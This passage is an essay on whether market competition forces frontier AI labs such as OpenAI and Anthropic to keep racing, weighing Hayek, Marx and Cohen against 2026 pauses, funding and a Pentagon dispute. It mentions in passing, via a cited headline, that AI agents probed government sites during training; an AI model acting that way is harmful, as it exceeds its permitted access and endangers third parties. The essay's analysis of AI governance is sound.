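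OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only burden it quantified was its new monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. So OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, which *Pacing the Frontier* said every company was under pressure not to do.

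OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, a new model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. But Astra was on sale within four weeks of the August announcement, and OpenAI could not keep up with demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough computing capacity for existing ones.

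This doesn't prove that the pause did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI might have sold more if Astra had come out earlier, and the delay to its largest training run would affect later models more than Astra. But customers had plainly not deserted OpenAI, which in September had enough buyers but too few computers.

The pause from 20 September to 1 October was OpenAI's second in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its newest models. ChatGPT and the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Paying customers therefore lost nothing immediately. But OpenAI said it would abandon the training run in which the incident happened and start a new one, so some of its work was wasted.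 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards the company had in place by November.

The same newspaper reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after incidents of its own, and had paused non-essential training. Anthropic had denied that it needed a general pause, but it too was giving up some development work. OpenAI's pauses would therefore have put it at less of a disadvantage than if Anthropic, its main rival, had put all its engineers to work on new products.

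OpenAI later said that its decision to pause training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. In early September, between the two pauses, Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement would be difficult and antitrust law might prevent it.

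Both pauses were short. A kettle firm that closed for two weeks would lose two weeks of sales, but OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. If it had stopped training for a year, its rivals would have released better models, and customers could easily have switched. The events of 2026 show that a leading lab can stop alone for about two weeks and stay in business, but we learn little from them about how much longer it could stop.

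### What the labs owe and what investors will pay for

A long pause would be difficult partly because the labs have raised, and promised to spend, so much money. In March 2025 OpenAI announced it was raising $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. That November, Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing. He expected its revenue to be running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

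If OpenAI spread those commitments evenly, it would have to pay $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. It could do so only if its sales grew very quickly or investors kept providing more money. Either would be harder if customers and investors thought its models were falling behind. But some of this pressure comes from OpenAI's own plans, because it took on the commitments knowing how fierce the competition was.

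Anthropic's valuation rose even faster. It was $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, when the company raised $30 billion. In all three funding rounds, investors bought into a company that had publicly promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than two weeks after the third round. It had clearly been able to raise capital with the pledge in place, although some investors may have doubted that it would ever have to act on it.

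Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Anthropic reportedly filed confidential papers for a listing a few days before it called for a way to slow down (Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026). Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was already tied to expectations about AI, so a general slowdown could reduce the savings of people who have never worked for a lab or chosen to invest in one.

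Safe Superintelligence shows that a lab can sometimes raise capital without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would leave its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no product.

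The company had no customers to lose to a faster rival, so at least one source of pressure was missing. But its investors were backing one of the most famous researchers in the field, and few other founders could expect the same terms. It also raised only a twentieth of what OpenAI announced that spring. Its example shows that investors don't always insist on quick sales, but not that a lab could pay for the largest training runs this way.

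### Competition for researchers

Safe Superintelligence faced competition for staff. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company.

In June 2025, when Meta was recruiting aggressively, Altman said on a podcast that it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his own employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a small number of senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had a reason to calm colleagues who had been offered far less. Even by Bosworth's account, a few researchers could command extraordinary sums.

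Several signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had moved between rivals. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI for Meta in 2025 and became chief scientist of its AI laboratory. Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024 and to Thinking Machines the next year. Owning a large data centre isn't enough to keep such people, and they take much of what they know when they leave.

Money and the chance to work on the best models attract them, but some may also leave a lab because it is moving too fast. Jan Leike, another signer, led safety research at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month.

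OpenAI lost more safety staff in 2026. By 19 August its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment work had recently left, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Freedman is an outsider, and the four may have had different reasons for leaving, but if he is right, the August pause helped OpenAI keep some of its staff. The usual argument that a lab which slows down will lose researchers to faster rivals omits the researchers who want it to slow down.

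### Whose word is this?

Most of the direct evidence that competition makes it hard to slow down comes from the labs and their employees. It includes the July statement, Anthropic's June request and its explanation of its new policy, and OpenAI's descriptions of what it lost by pausing. The labs know more about their own finances and research than anyone else, but they benefit in several ways if people believe them.

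One benefit is that the public will blame each company less for going ahead if it accepts that no company can slow down alone. A company that does pause also looks more responsible if the pause was expensive, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise "great cost" and little reason to say that customers had hardly noticed.

A general slowdown could also help whichever company is already ahead. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation when it asked for a way to pause, and Fudan University pointed out that the request came soon after Anthropic's reported filing for a share listing. Some investors will take a warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to design its own successor as a promise of enormous profits. Many of the employees who signed in July probably owned shares in their companies and stood to gain from a successful listing.

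There are still reasons to take the labs' testimony seriously. Employees of fierce rivals endorsed the same sentence, most of them by name. They asked for a system that could one day restrict their own work. Labs that publicly warn they might lose control of their models also risk stricter regulation or losing investors. Anthropic's admission that the situation it feared had not yet arisen is especially credible, because it weakened the company's case for changing its policy.

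Other evidence doesn't depend on trusting what the labs say about their motives. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, whether a company is accepting new subscribers, who has resigned and how much investors have paid for shares. In 2026 this evidence mostly suggested that labs could hold back for weeks or months without losing their customers or their funding. It doesn't show what they would have gained by going faster, or what would happen to a lab that stopped for much longer.

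### A demand from the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic also came under pressure from the US Defense Department, which had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the company the previous summer. Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of people in the United States. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to permit every lawful use. If Anthropic refused, he would end the contract and label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use for sabotage. The label would keep defence contractors from using Claude in their military work, so Anthropic stood to lose business with other companies too.

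Anthropic refused. The department stopped using Claude and applied the label, and hours later its rival OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, Axios reported. Within days, however, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, which suggests that the refusal was popular with ordinary customers.

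Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The company kept some of its work with the security agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* mentions June reports that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations.

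That same month the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. To comply, the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks, as Nolan reported. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Anthropic's suspension lasted longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses, and it took away products that customers were already using.

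## Which account fits the AI labs better

In 2026 the Defense Department made a demand of Anthropic, set a deadline and named a penalty. Market competition could push the company to train its models faster without any rival telling it to. Hayek would treat that difference as decisive, while Marx and Cohen would look at what the company could still do under each pressure.

### Who is threatening a lab?

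To apply Hayek's definition, we have to find out whether anyone threatens a lab with harm in order to direct what it does. If the threat is only to withhold something, we also have to ask whether the lab could do without it.

Rivals usually fail this test. When OpenAI releases a better model, it hopes to win Anthropic's customers and would be glad if Anthropic did nothing in response. A competitor's new model fits Hayek's description of how other people may "alter the social landscape" to which someone has adapted their plans, making that person reconsider everything without directing what they do next.

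A rival could come closer to coercion by pushing other labs to slow down. Suppose a lab announced that it would pause if the others did, and that otherwise it would sell its models below cost until they gave in. With the second part, the lab would be threatening harm to change what the others do. Anthropic's offer in June was only to pause if the others did. It gave the other labs an extra option without taking any away, so it coerced nobody under the condition Hayek added in 1961.

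Most investors don't meet Hayek's test for coercion either. Someone who sells shares in a lab because it has fallen behind isn't trying to make it do anything. An investor who will put in money only if the lab drops a safety pledge wants to change its conduct, but Hayek would treat this as a condition, like the famous painter's fee, as long as the lab can raise the money elsewhere. Finding other investors may be easy if the lab needs $50 million but very hard if it needs $20 billion.

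Suppose a fund has promised a lab $20 billion in four payments, and the lab has relied on that promise to order computing power. When the lab has a month's cash left, the fund's manager refuses to make the third payment unless the lab releases a model that its safety team wants to hold back. Hayek could hardly deny that this is coercion, because the lab had counted on the money much as his settlers had counted on the water, and the manager is using that dependence to direct the lab.

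AI labs cannot do without chips and cloud computing, but Hayek would not object much if suppliers merely charged a lot for them. But if a lab had only one possible supplier, and that supplier threatened to fill its orders last unless the lab stopped testing a competitor's chips, that would be the kind of discrimination he wanted the law to prohibit. Labs have some protection because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI chips. However, Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company and competes with it, so one threat from Google could put Anthropic's money, chips and customers at risk together. This makes coercion possible, but it is not evidence that Google has tried it.

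Staff can threaten a lab together, whereas a researcher who leaves for better pay is only accepting another offer. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wanted to change what the board did, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on without them, so their threat comes close to meeting Hayek's test for coercion. Altman was back within days. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat believable, but the demand came from OpenAI's own staff, and it wasn't for faster training.

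Disapproval is a milder pressure. Hayek thought it clearer not to describe public pressure to conform as coercion, so on his account a chief executive isn't coerced just because colleagues think him timid or reckless.

The Defense Department easily passes the test. If it had only ended its contract with Anthropic, it would have been a customer that stopped buying. But it also applied a "supply chain risk" label, which restricted how other companies could use Claude in their defence work, and the defence secretary had offered to withhold the label if Anthropic gave in.

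Courts have since ruled differently on the two legal designations behind the label. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The judges split two to one, and the majority thought the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

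Neither ruling settles whether the department was coercing Anthropic in Hayek's sense, since he counts even lawful punishment as coercion. He would ask what the officials were trying to achieve. If they had distrusted Claude and told their contractors to avoid it, Anthropic might have lost just as much business without anyone coercing it. The deadline shows that they wanted to change Anthropic's conduct.

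This was only attempted coercion, because Anthropic refused. Within days of that refusal, it had also withdrawn its pledge to pause even if other labs did not, giving competition as one of its main reasons. So Anthropic resisted what Hayek would call coercion but gave way, at least in part, to competition, which he would not call coercion. His definition helps identify who is trying to control a lab, but it is a poor guide to which pressures change what labs do.

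### Where Marx's mechanism fits

Marx wanted to explain how pressure can change what owners do even when nobody gives orders. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, describes something similar. He thinks that, unless something changes, the race will favour those prepared to "move fastest and accept the most risk".

Competition can make the AI industry less careful without any chief executive becoming greedier or changing their mind. Suppose four of five labs test each new model for three extra months and the fifth doesn't. Customers who want the best model available will often find it at the fifth lab, which can then hire more researchers and buy more chips. After a few years it trains most of the leading models, and the industry as a whole is less careful. This is the best case for applying Marx to AI. *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, similarly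 predicts that if a lab delayed a release for three months while a competitor brought out its next model within a week, the slower lab would lose developers, business customers and the confidence of its investors.

Marx's account of investment also fits the labs. In chapter 24 of *Capital*, he says that competition compels a capitalist to keep "extending his capital, in order to preserve it". A lab might spend $2 billion on a model and earn $3 billion from it in the first year. If a rival then releases a better one, the old model might earn only $1 billion in the second year, although it works as well as before. To get back to $3 billion, the lab would have to train a new model, which might cost $4 billion, twice as much as the first.

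In the same chapter, Marx observes that a display of wealth can become a business necessity because it helps owners get credit. The enormous computing projects that labs announce may serve a similar purpose. Besides providing computing power, they are a sign to investors that a lab means to stay in front, so a lab that spends modestly may look as if it is giving up.

But competition can also reward caution. Thezvi argues that it would be "selfishly good" for each lab to move resources from raw capabilities into alignment and safety, because he expects people would then use and buy more AI. If he is right, labs that neglect this work are making a mistake that competition doesn't force on them. He may be too optimistic about customers, who can judge a model's ability much more easily than its safety.

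### Where it doesn't fit

In Marx's imagined trade, an owner who loses a shilling a day on each worker has to change his methods before his savings run out. OpenAI, by contrast, has grown enormously while losing money. According to 华尔街见闻, it was still losing money in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made its first profit. Investors have covered such losses because they expect far larger profits later.

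The pressure on a loss-making lab therefore depends heavily on what investors believe about the future. A lab may keep its funding after slowing down if it persuades them that it is still ahead, and it may lose funding after a disappointing release even if it never slowed. Persuasion would not have helped the producers in Marx's example, who faced a price of tenpence, though Marx knew about speculation and could have extended his account to cover it.

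OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Marx would probably have expected little from this, because it allows a well-meaning director to give up some profit but doesn't stop a rival from taking the company's customers.

The founders' motives are a bigger difficulty for Marx's account. Marx writes that the capitalist, like the miser, wants wealth for its own sake. He treats this as a personal quirk in the miser, but in the capitalist as the effect of a "social mechanism, of which he is but one of the wheels". OpenAI's founders don't fit this well. They set it up in 2015 as a non-profit with nothing to sell, and they already hoped to build AI that matched human abilities. Competition therefore doesn't explain why they started, though it may explain why it is hard for them to stop.

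Such motives can make a race more intense. A founder who believes that humanity's future depends on who builds the most powerful AI will find it much harder to quit than an owner who only wants money and can sell up and retire, as six of the kettle makers did.

Marx also explained why owners ignored the damage they did to workers' health. He compared them to speculators in a stock-market swindle, who all know that the crash must come, but each hope it will fall on a neighbour after they have put their own gold in safety. This explanation fits some harms from AI well enough, such as an attack on another company's computers, but not a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI, because nobody would be safe. A lab leader who fears such a catastrophe and goes ahead anyway presumably thinks either that it is unlikely or that it would be more likely if another lab were leading.

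### What else could a lab do?

A lab that wants to avoid racing could slow down alone, go into another business or close. Under Cohen's test, it is forced to keep pace only if each of these would be both worse than keeping pace and particularly bad.

Labs have already slowed down on their own for short periods. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, or about 15% of the year. The real loss would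 be smaller, because its researchers could keep using older models.

Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But that disadvantage only makes slowing down a worse option, and neither company's delays seem to have brought it near ruin. By Cohen's test, competition has not forced these labs to avoid delays of a few weeks. A two-year delay might well be particularly bad for a lab, but no leading lab has tried one.

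A lab could also stop training frontier models and instead sell tools built on other companies' models, or test those models for safety. This might suit a small lab with few debts, but it would be much harder for OpenAI. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's finance chief put its commitments to rent servers at up to $600 billion over five years. That is an average of up to $120 billion a year, far more than a modest software business is likely to earn.

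Closing would end the company, but, as with Halden Appliances, we also have to ask who would suffer. Neither the founders of a leading lab nor its best-known researchers are forced to keep racing. The founders are often very rich and could live comfortably without the lab, and the researchers could find other work within days. Some of these researchers have resigned because they thought their lab was moving too fast.

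Others who work for a lab may have less choice. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job might have to move her family abroad if she refused an assignment. A contractor who earns $20 an hour grading a model's answers may need the money right away. Their position is like that of Marx's workers, and they have almost no say in how fast the lab develops AI.

### Survival, profit and influence

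When labs describe what they would lose by slowing down, they often don't distinguish between the company's survival, its profits, and its influence over how AI turns out.

A threat to survival would be the best evidence that a lab is forced to keep pace. It is also the hardest to show, since the short delays of 2026 didn't threaten any leading lab's survival. A long delay would more plausibly threaten a company that has promised to spend far more than it earns.

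The prospect of losing profit does not usually force anyone to act. If a lab would earn $3 billion instead of $15 billion by slowing down, its shareholders have a reason to complain, but they still own a profitable company. Altman appears to agree. According to 华尔街见闻, he said that people who think OpenAI won't pause for fear of losing business deeply misunderstand it. If he meant this, lost profits are not what keeps OpenAI from pausing.

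Anthropic argues that careful developers who stop will lose influence to careless ones who don't. The resulting harm can still count under Cohen's test, although it would fall on the whole world rather than on the lab alone. A father who pays a ransom for his daughter is forced to pay, even though the kidnappers never threatened him. Similarly, if a lab could prevent a catastrophe only by staying at the frontier, it might have no acceptable alternative.

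Whether that is true depends on how the lab affects the others. Suppose a careful lab has a one-in-five chance of being the first to build a dangerously powerful system. If it gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 6%, and if any other lab does, it is 10%. By staying in the race, the careful lab reduces the overall chance from 10% to 9.2% (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10). But suppose its presence also makes the others hurry, which adds one percentage point to the risk whoever wins. The overall chance would then be 10.2%, and the careful lab would reduce it by leaving.

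The leaders of any lab can make the argument from influence, and several may sincerely believe it. But if the leaders of five labs each think the world is safest with their own lab in front, at least four of them are wrong.

The argument also gives a lab no reason to insist on winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A lab that wants only a good outcome could do the same. A lab that would refuse to help even a rival it trusted probably wants something else as well, such as profit or glory.

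### Five labs and a locked room

In Cohen's locked room, any one of the ten prisoners can leave, but they cannot all leave. AI labs are in almost the opposite position, because they could all slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind.

Suppose five labs each sell $50 billion of AI services a year. A lab that slows down while any other keeps pace loses $12 billion in sales, and the labs that keep pace split the lost sales equally. If all five slow down, customers have no reason to switch.

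| Labs that slow down | Sales of each slower lab | Sales of each lab that keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | none are slower | $50 billion |
| One | $38 billion | $53 billion |
| Two | $38 billion | $58 billion |
| Three | $38 billion | $68 billion |
| Four | $38 billion | $98 billion |
| Five | $50 billion | none keep pace |

A lab sells more by keeping pace, whatever the other four do. Yet if all five keep pace, they sell no more than if all five had slowed down, and they run a greater risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and 凤凰网's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), a Chinese report of an Axios story, applies the term to the labs. The last lab to join a slowdown has the most to gain by holding out, since it could sell $98 billion instead of $50 billion. That helps explain why Anthropic wanted everybody to be able to verify any pause.

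A lab can have a strong reason to keep pace without being forced to. A lab with costs of $35 billion a year might still make a $3 billion profit after slowing down alone. A second lab, whose signed contracts raise its costs to $45 billion, would lose $7 billion a year if it did the same, and would eventually run out of money. Both labs face the same rivals and customers, but only the second can plausibly say that slowing down for long would ruin it.

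All five labs can slow down together, so Cohen's ratio for slowing down is five out of five, and they are not collectively unfree to do it. But only one lab can have the best model, so the ratio for leading is one out of five, and they are collectively unfree to lead.

| Action | Can one do it alone? | Can all do it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Cohen's room | Yes, if nobody else has left | No |
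| Slow down | Yes, at a cost | Yes |
| Slow down without losing ground | Not while the others keep pace | Yes |
| Lead the race | Only if it beats the others | No |

Another difference is that each of Cohen's prisoners is free to leave the room because none of the others is trying to, whereas all five labs are trying to lead the race, so none of them can count on doing so.

"We can't slow down" therefore often means "We can't slow down and still be sure of leading". That is true, but it is a weak complaint because, as with Cohen's bus conductors, the unfreedom matters only if the alternative is much worse. How bad it is to come second depends on the three kinds of loss. A lab that came second would probably survive, though it might earn less. Whether it should worry about losing influence would depend on who came first.

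The five labs aren't collectively unfree in Cohen's sense, though they face serious difficulties in slowing down together. They can't rely on one another, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signers whom thezvi quotes, mentions antitrust law as a further obstacle. A law against agreements between competitors might stop the five from signing a joint plan, but each could still decide on its own to slow down, and nothing would prevent all five from doing so in the same week.

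If a sixth lab refused to slow down, the other five could still slow down together, but they would lose ground to it. Whether "all" the labs can slow down without losing ground depends on whether we count Chinese labs and companies that don't exist yet.

A general slowdown would hurt some labs more than others. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the labs' position in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that the labs had no formal agreement. Such a rule favors the leader, while a lab in fifth place would have to give up its chance of catching up and so has a reason to refuse that the leader doesn't have.

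### Pressure of their own making

Ruth Marlow could do almost nothing about the price of kettles. If she had closed her firm a year earlier, Brightwell would still have found its new method, and hardly anyone outside the town would have noticed. By contrast, there are only a few frontier AI labs, and each creates a large part of the pressure on the others. When OpenAI releases a model or Anthropic raises $30 billion, the other labs have to respond.

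The leaders of the main AI labs know one another, and some used to work together, which is a problem for anyone who describes the race as an impersonal market force. Hayek had in mind prices that result from the choices of thousands of people who have never met. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday in September, which thousands of strangers could not have done. However, endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one, and three days later Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, still thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

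The labs also helped start the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build AI more safely, and their company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Labs then chose to promise investors rapid growth and sign contracts they could pay for only by growing. Quartz notes that Amodei's essay calling the money at stake in AI a "trap" also reads as a positioning statement for his company. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

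A lab's defenders can reply that if it had not entered the race, somebody else would have. That is sometimes true, but it is less convincing for the companies that set the pace than for those that follow. Defenders can also point out that pressure is real no matter who created it, just as a driver who chose to speed onto an icy road still can't stop in time.

Cohen points out that we have to ask when someone is forced. A lab that signed huge contracts in 2025 may have to keep pace in 2027 to pay for them, but that doesn't mean it was forced to sign. And if it signs more contracts in 2026, it can't blame competition alone for having even less choice in 2028.

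Cohen's account fits labs' current decisions better than Marx's. Competition makes a delay of a few weeks expensive, but labs have chosen such delays and survived. Marx's account is more useful for the industry over several years, because labs that hold back for long may lose money and researchers to those that don't, and their leaders' good intentions won't prevent it. But there is less evidence for this than many people in the industry assume. If Anthropic resumes training in January and still has its customers and investors, that will be one more example of a short delay that a lab survived. We would learn much more if a leading lab stopped for a year while its rivals carried on.

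## What each account implies for blame and for law

When an AI lab says that competition leaves it no choice, it is partly asking not to be blamed. Hayek would be reluctant to agree. In the fifth chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*, he argues that liberty and responsibility are inseparable, so free people must bear the consequences of their actions and accept praise or blame for them. In the introduction, he quotes an ideal in which each person has the "privileges and responsibility" of deciding how to act within a fixed framework of rights and duties. Since he thinks competition leaves people free, he has to conclude that Ruth Marlow is responsible for dismissing 20 workers, and a lab for the models it releases.

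Both of them may still have faced a hard choice. A surgeon with two dying patients and one operating theatre has a terrible decision to make, though nobody is coercing her. Saying that nobody coerced Ruth means only that nobody used a threat to direct her. It doesn't settle how hard her choice was or how far that excuses her.

Hayek thinks we hold people responsible mainly to influence how they act in future, not to claim that they could have acted differently, given who they were. By that standard, it makes sense to blame the managers of Halden Appliances, the large kettle maker with $30 million in reserve, if they dismiss 200 people when they could let the workforce shrink gradually. Blaming Ruth for cutting her wage bill achieves little if she would otherwise have lost her house. But she still decided which 20 people to dismiss and how much notice to give them, and competition doesn't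 excuse her if she picked the two who had complained about faulty wiring.

Hayek also says that people should be responsible only for effects they can foresee, and that they should answer for their own actions, not for those of others who are equally free. This counts against a lab that releases a risky model because a careless rival would otherwise release a worse one. The lab could reply that it can foresee what its rival will do, so it must consider the consequences of holding back. That reply is fair if the lab has evidence for its forecast beyond the fact that rivals exist.

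### Creatures of their circumstances

In the preface to the first edition of *Capital* (1867), Marx declines to make an individual responsible for social relations "whose creature he socially remains", which seems to excuse owners. Yet in the chapter on the working day, he imagines a worker who tells his employer, "you rob me". The worker reckons that he could last 30 years at a reasonable pace. If overwork wears him out in ten, his employer uses up three days of his strength for every day's pay.

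The two passages are compatible if the preface is about the system and the accusation is about how people behave within it. No mill owner invented wage labour, but some started their engines a quarter of an hour early while others obeyed the law. In the slump of 1857–58, the factory inspector Leonard Horner reported that 122 mills in his district had given up and another 143 stood idle. Owners were under pressure, but the inspectors' report still blamed the illegal overwork on "unscrupulous men" who wanted the extra profit. On this reading, an owner may be excused for paying the market wage, but not for stealing ten minutes from his workers' dinner break. A lab could similarly argue that it has to sell AI in the market as it exists, but this would not excuse hiding a bad test result.

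Cohen's test doesn't settle whether someone is to blame, because people can be forced to do things they do gladly. Suppose Ruth is 45 and would lose her home if the firm closed, but has wanted to get rid of half her staff for years. When Brightwell cuts its price, she is forced to cut the wage bill, but she does it gladly, and not because she has to. Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1969 essay that having no alternative excuses people only if they acted solely because they had none. If he is right, lab leaders who would rush to build the most powerful AI even without rivals can't use their rivals as an excuse.

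Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a good deal of responsibility on behalf of AI developers. In his September essay, he called building AI too fast "reckless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that the technology's dangers are a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers choose to do and on the societies that govern them. Both matter because a developer that chooses well may lose ground to one that chooses badly, and blame alone may not stop the one that chooses badly.

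### A limit that a clock can check

Marx thought that law could limit overwork. He writes that the Factory Acts "curb the passion of capital" by forcibly limiting the working day, although the state that passed them was "ruled by capitalist and landlord". In his account, that state acted because the workers' movement was becoming more threatening and because overwork was exhausting the workforce, much as careless farming had exhausted the soil, and not out of a sense of fairness. He thought the owner had a buyer's right to the longest possible day and the worker had a seller's right to a normal one, and that "between equal rights force decides".

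Hayek accepted laws of this kind too. In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, he says that limiting working hours, requiring sanitary arrangements and banning poisonous substances are all compatible with competition. He judges each measure by whether its benefits exceed its costs. He adds that restrictions on production methods must affect all potential producers equally and must not be an indirect way of controlling prices or quantities. He could therefore have supported the law that 26 pottery firms helped bring about in 1864, as long as he thought its benefits exceeded its costs.

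Hayek and Marx agree that a society may impose a general limit on a whole trade, even one that owners would not observe on their own. They disagree about where such limits lead. In an 1864 address to the International Working Men's Association, Marx treated the ten-hour day as a victory for "social production controlled by social foresight" over the blind rule of supply and demand. He wanted workers to go on to own the means of production in common and run them according to a plan. In Hayek's view, the same law still let supply and demand determine nearly everything except the length of the day. He thought no planner could know enough to replace them, and that a state which owned every workplace could starve its critics.

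The Factory Act of 1850 set a simple limit of ten and a half hours of work on each of the first five days and seven and a half on Saturday, or 60 hours a week, which an inspector could check with a clock. Some owners still broke it, and the inspectors reported that a convicted owner's fine was often smaller than what he had gained. An AI law would have the same problem if its fines were smaller than the profits from breaking it.

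### A speed limit for AI

Amodei's second essay proposes principles for a law that would bind AI developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside a lab with much the same access as its employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier generally.

Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators resemble factory rules. They regulate how a company works but let it decide what to make, so they could meet Hayek's conditions if they applied to every developer. A speed limit on AI development is harder to classify. If it restricts how much better next year's models may be, it comes close to controlling what companies sell, which Hayek opposed. But he also compared good laws to the rules of the road, which don't tell drivers where to go, and a speed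 limit could be that sort of rule.

A road sign can give a speed limit as a number, but there is no accepted number yet for when AI is improving too fast. Officials would therefore have to judge particular models, knowing which companies would gain or lose from each decision. Hayek would be wary of a law that is worded generally but gives experts that much discretion. In the introduction to *The Constitution of Liberty*, he warns that people are "much too ready to leave the decision to the expert".

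Marx would have asked whose interests the officials served. He admired the English factory inspectors, who worked for a state run by owners but published detailed evidence against those owners. Their example suggests that officials can restrain an industry even under a government friendly to it, if they are independent and can enter its buildings.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking for the slowdown, is currently winning the race. This is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. The pottery owners also had their own interests, and the law they got still shortened children's hours.

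### "If every other major lab does the same"

Labs could also make promises to one another without waiting for a law. On 11 July 2026, a few hundred people marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly did so. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand because the companies could meet it. He noted that Anthropic's offer in June was similar, though with extra clauses. Anthropic said only that it expected to pause, which is weaker than a commitment.

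A pledge like this makes it harder for a lab to use competition as an excuse. A lab that says it would stop if its rivals did has little reason not to promise to, because the promise binds it only once they have stopped. It might still refuse because it expects the others to cheat, or because it is in fifth place and unwilling to stay there. But then it would have to give that reason instead of saying that it has no choice.

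However, if each lab pledges to stop if the others do, no lab has to stop first. Five friends beside a cold lake could each promise to jump in if the other four do, and all stay on the bank without breaking a promise. The labs would need to name a date, or an event such as a failed safety test, on which they would all stop.

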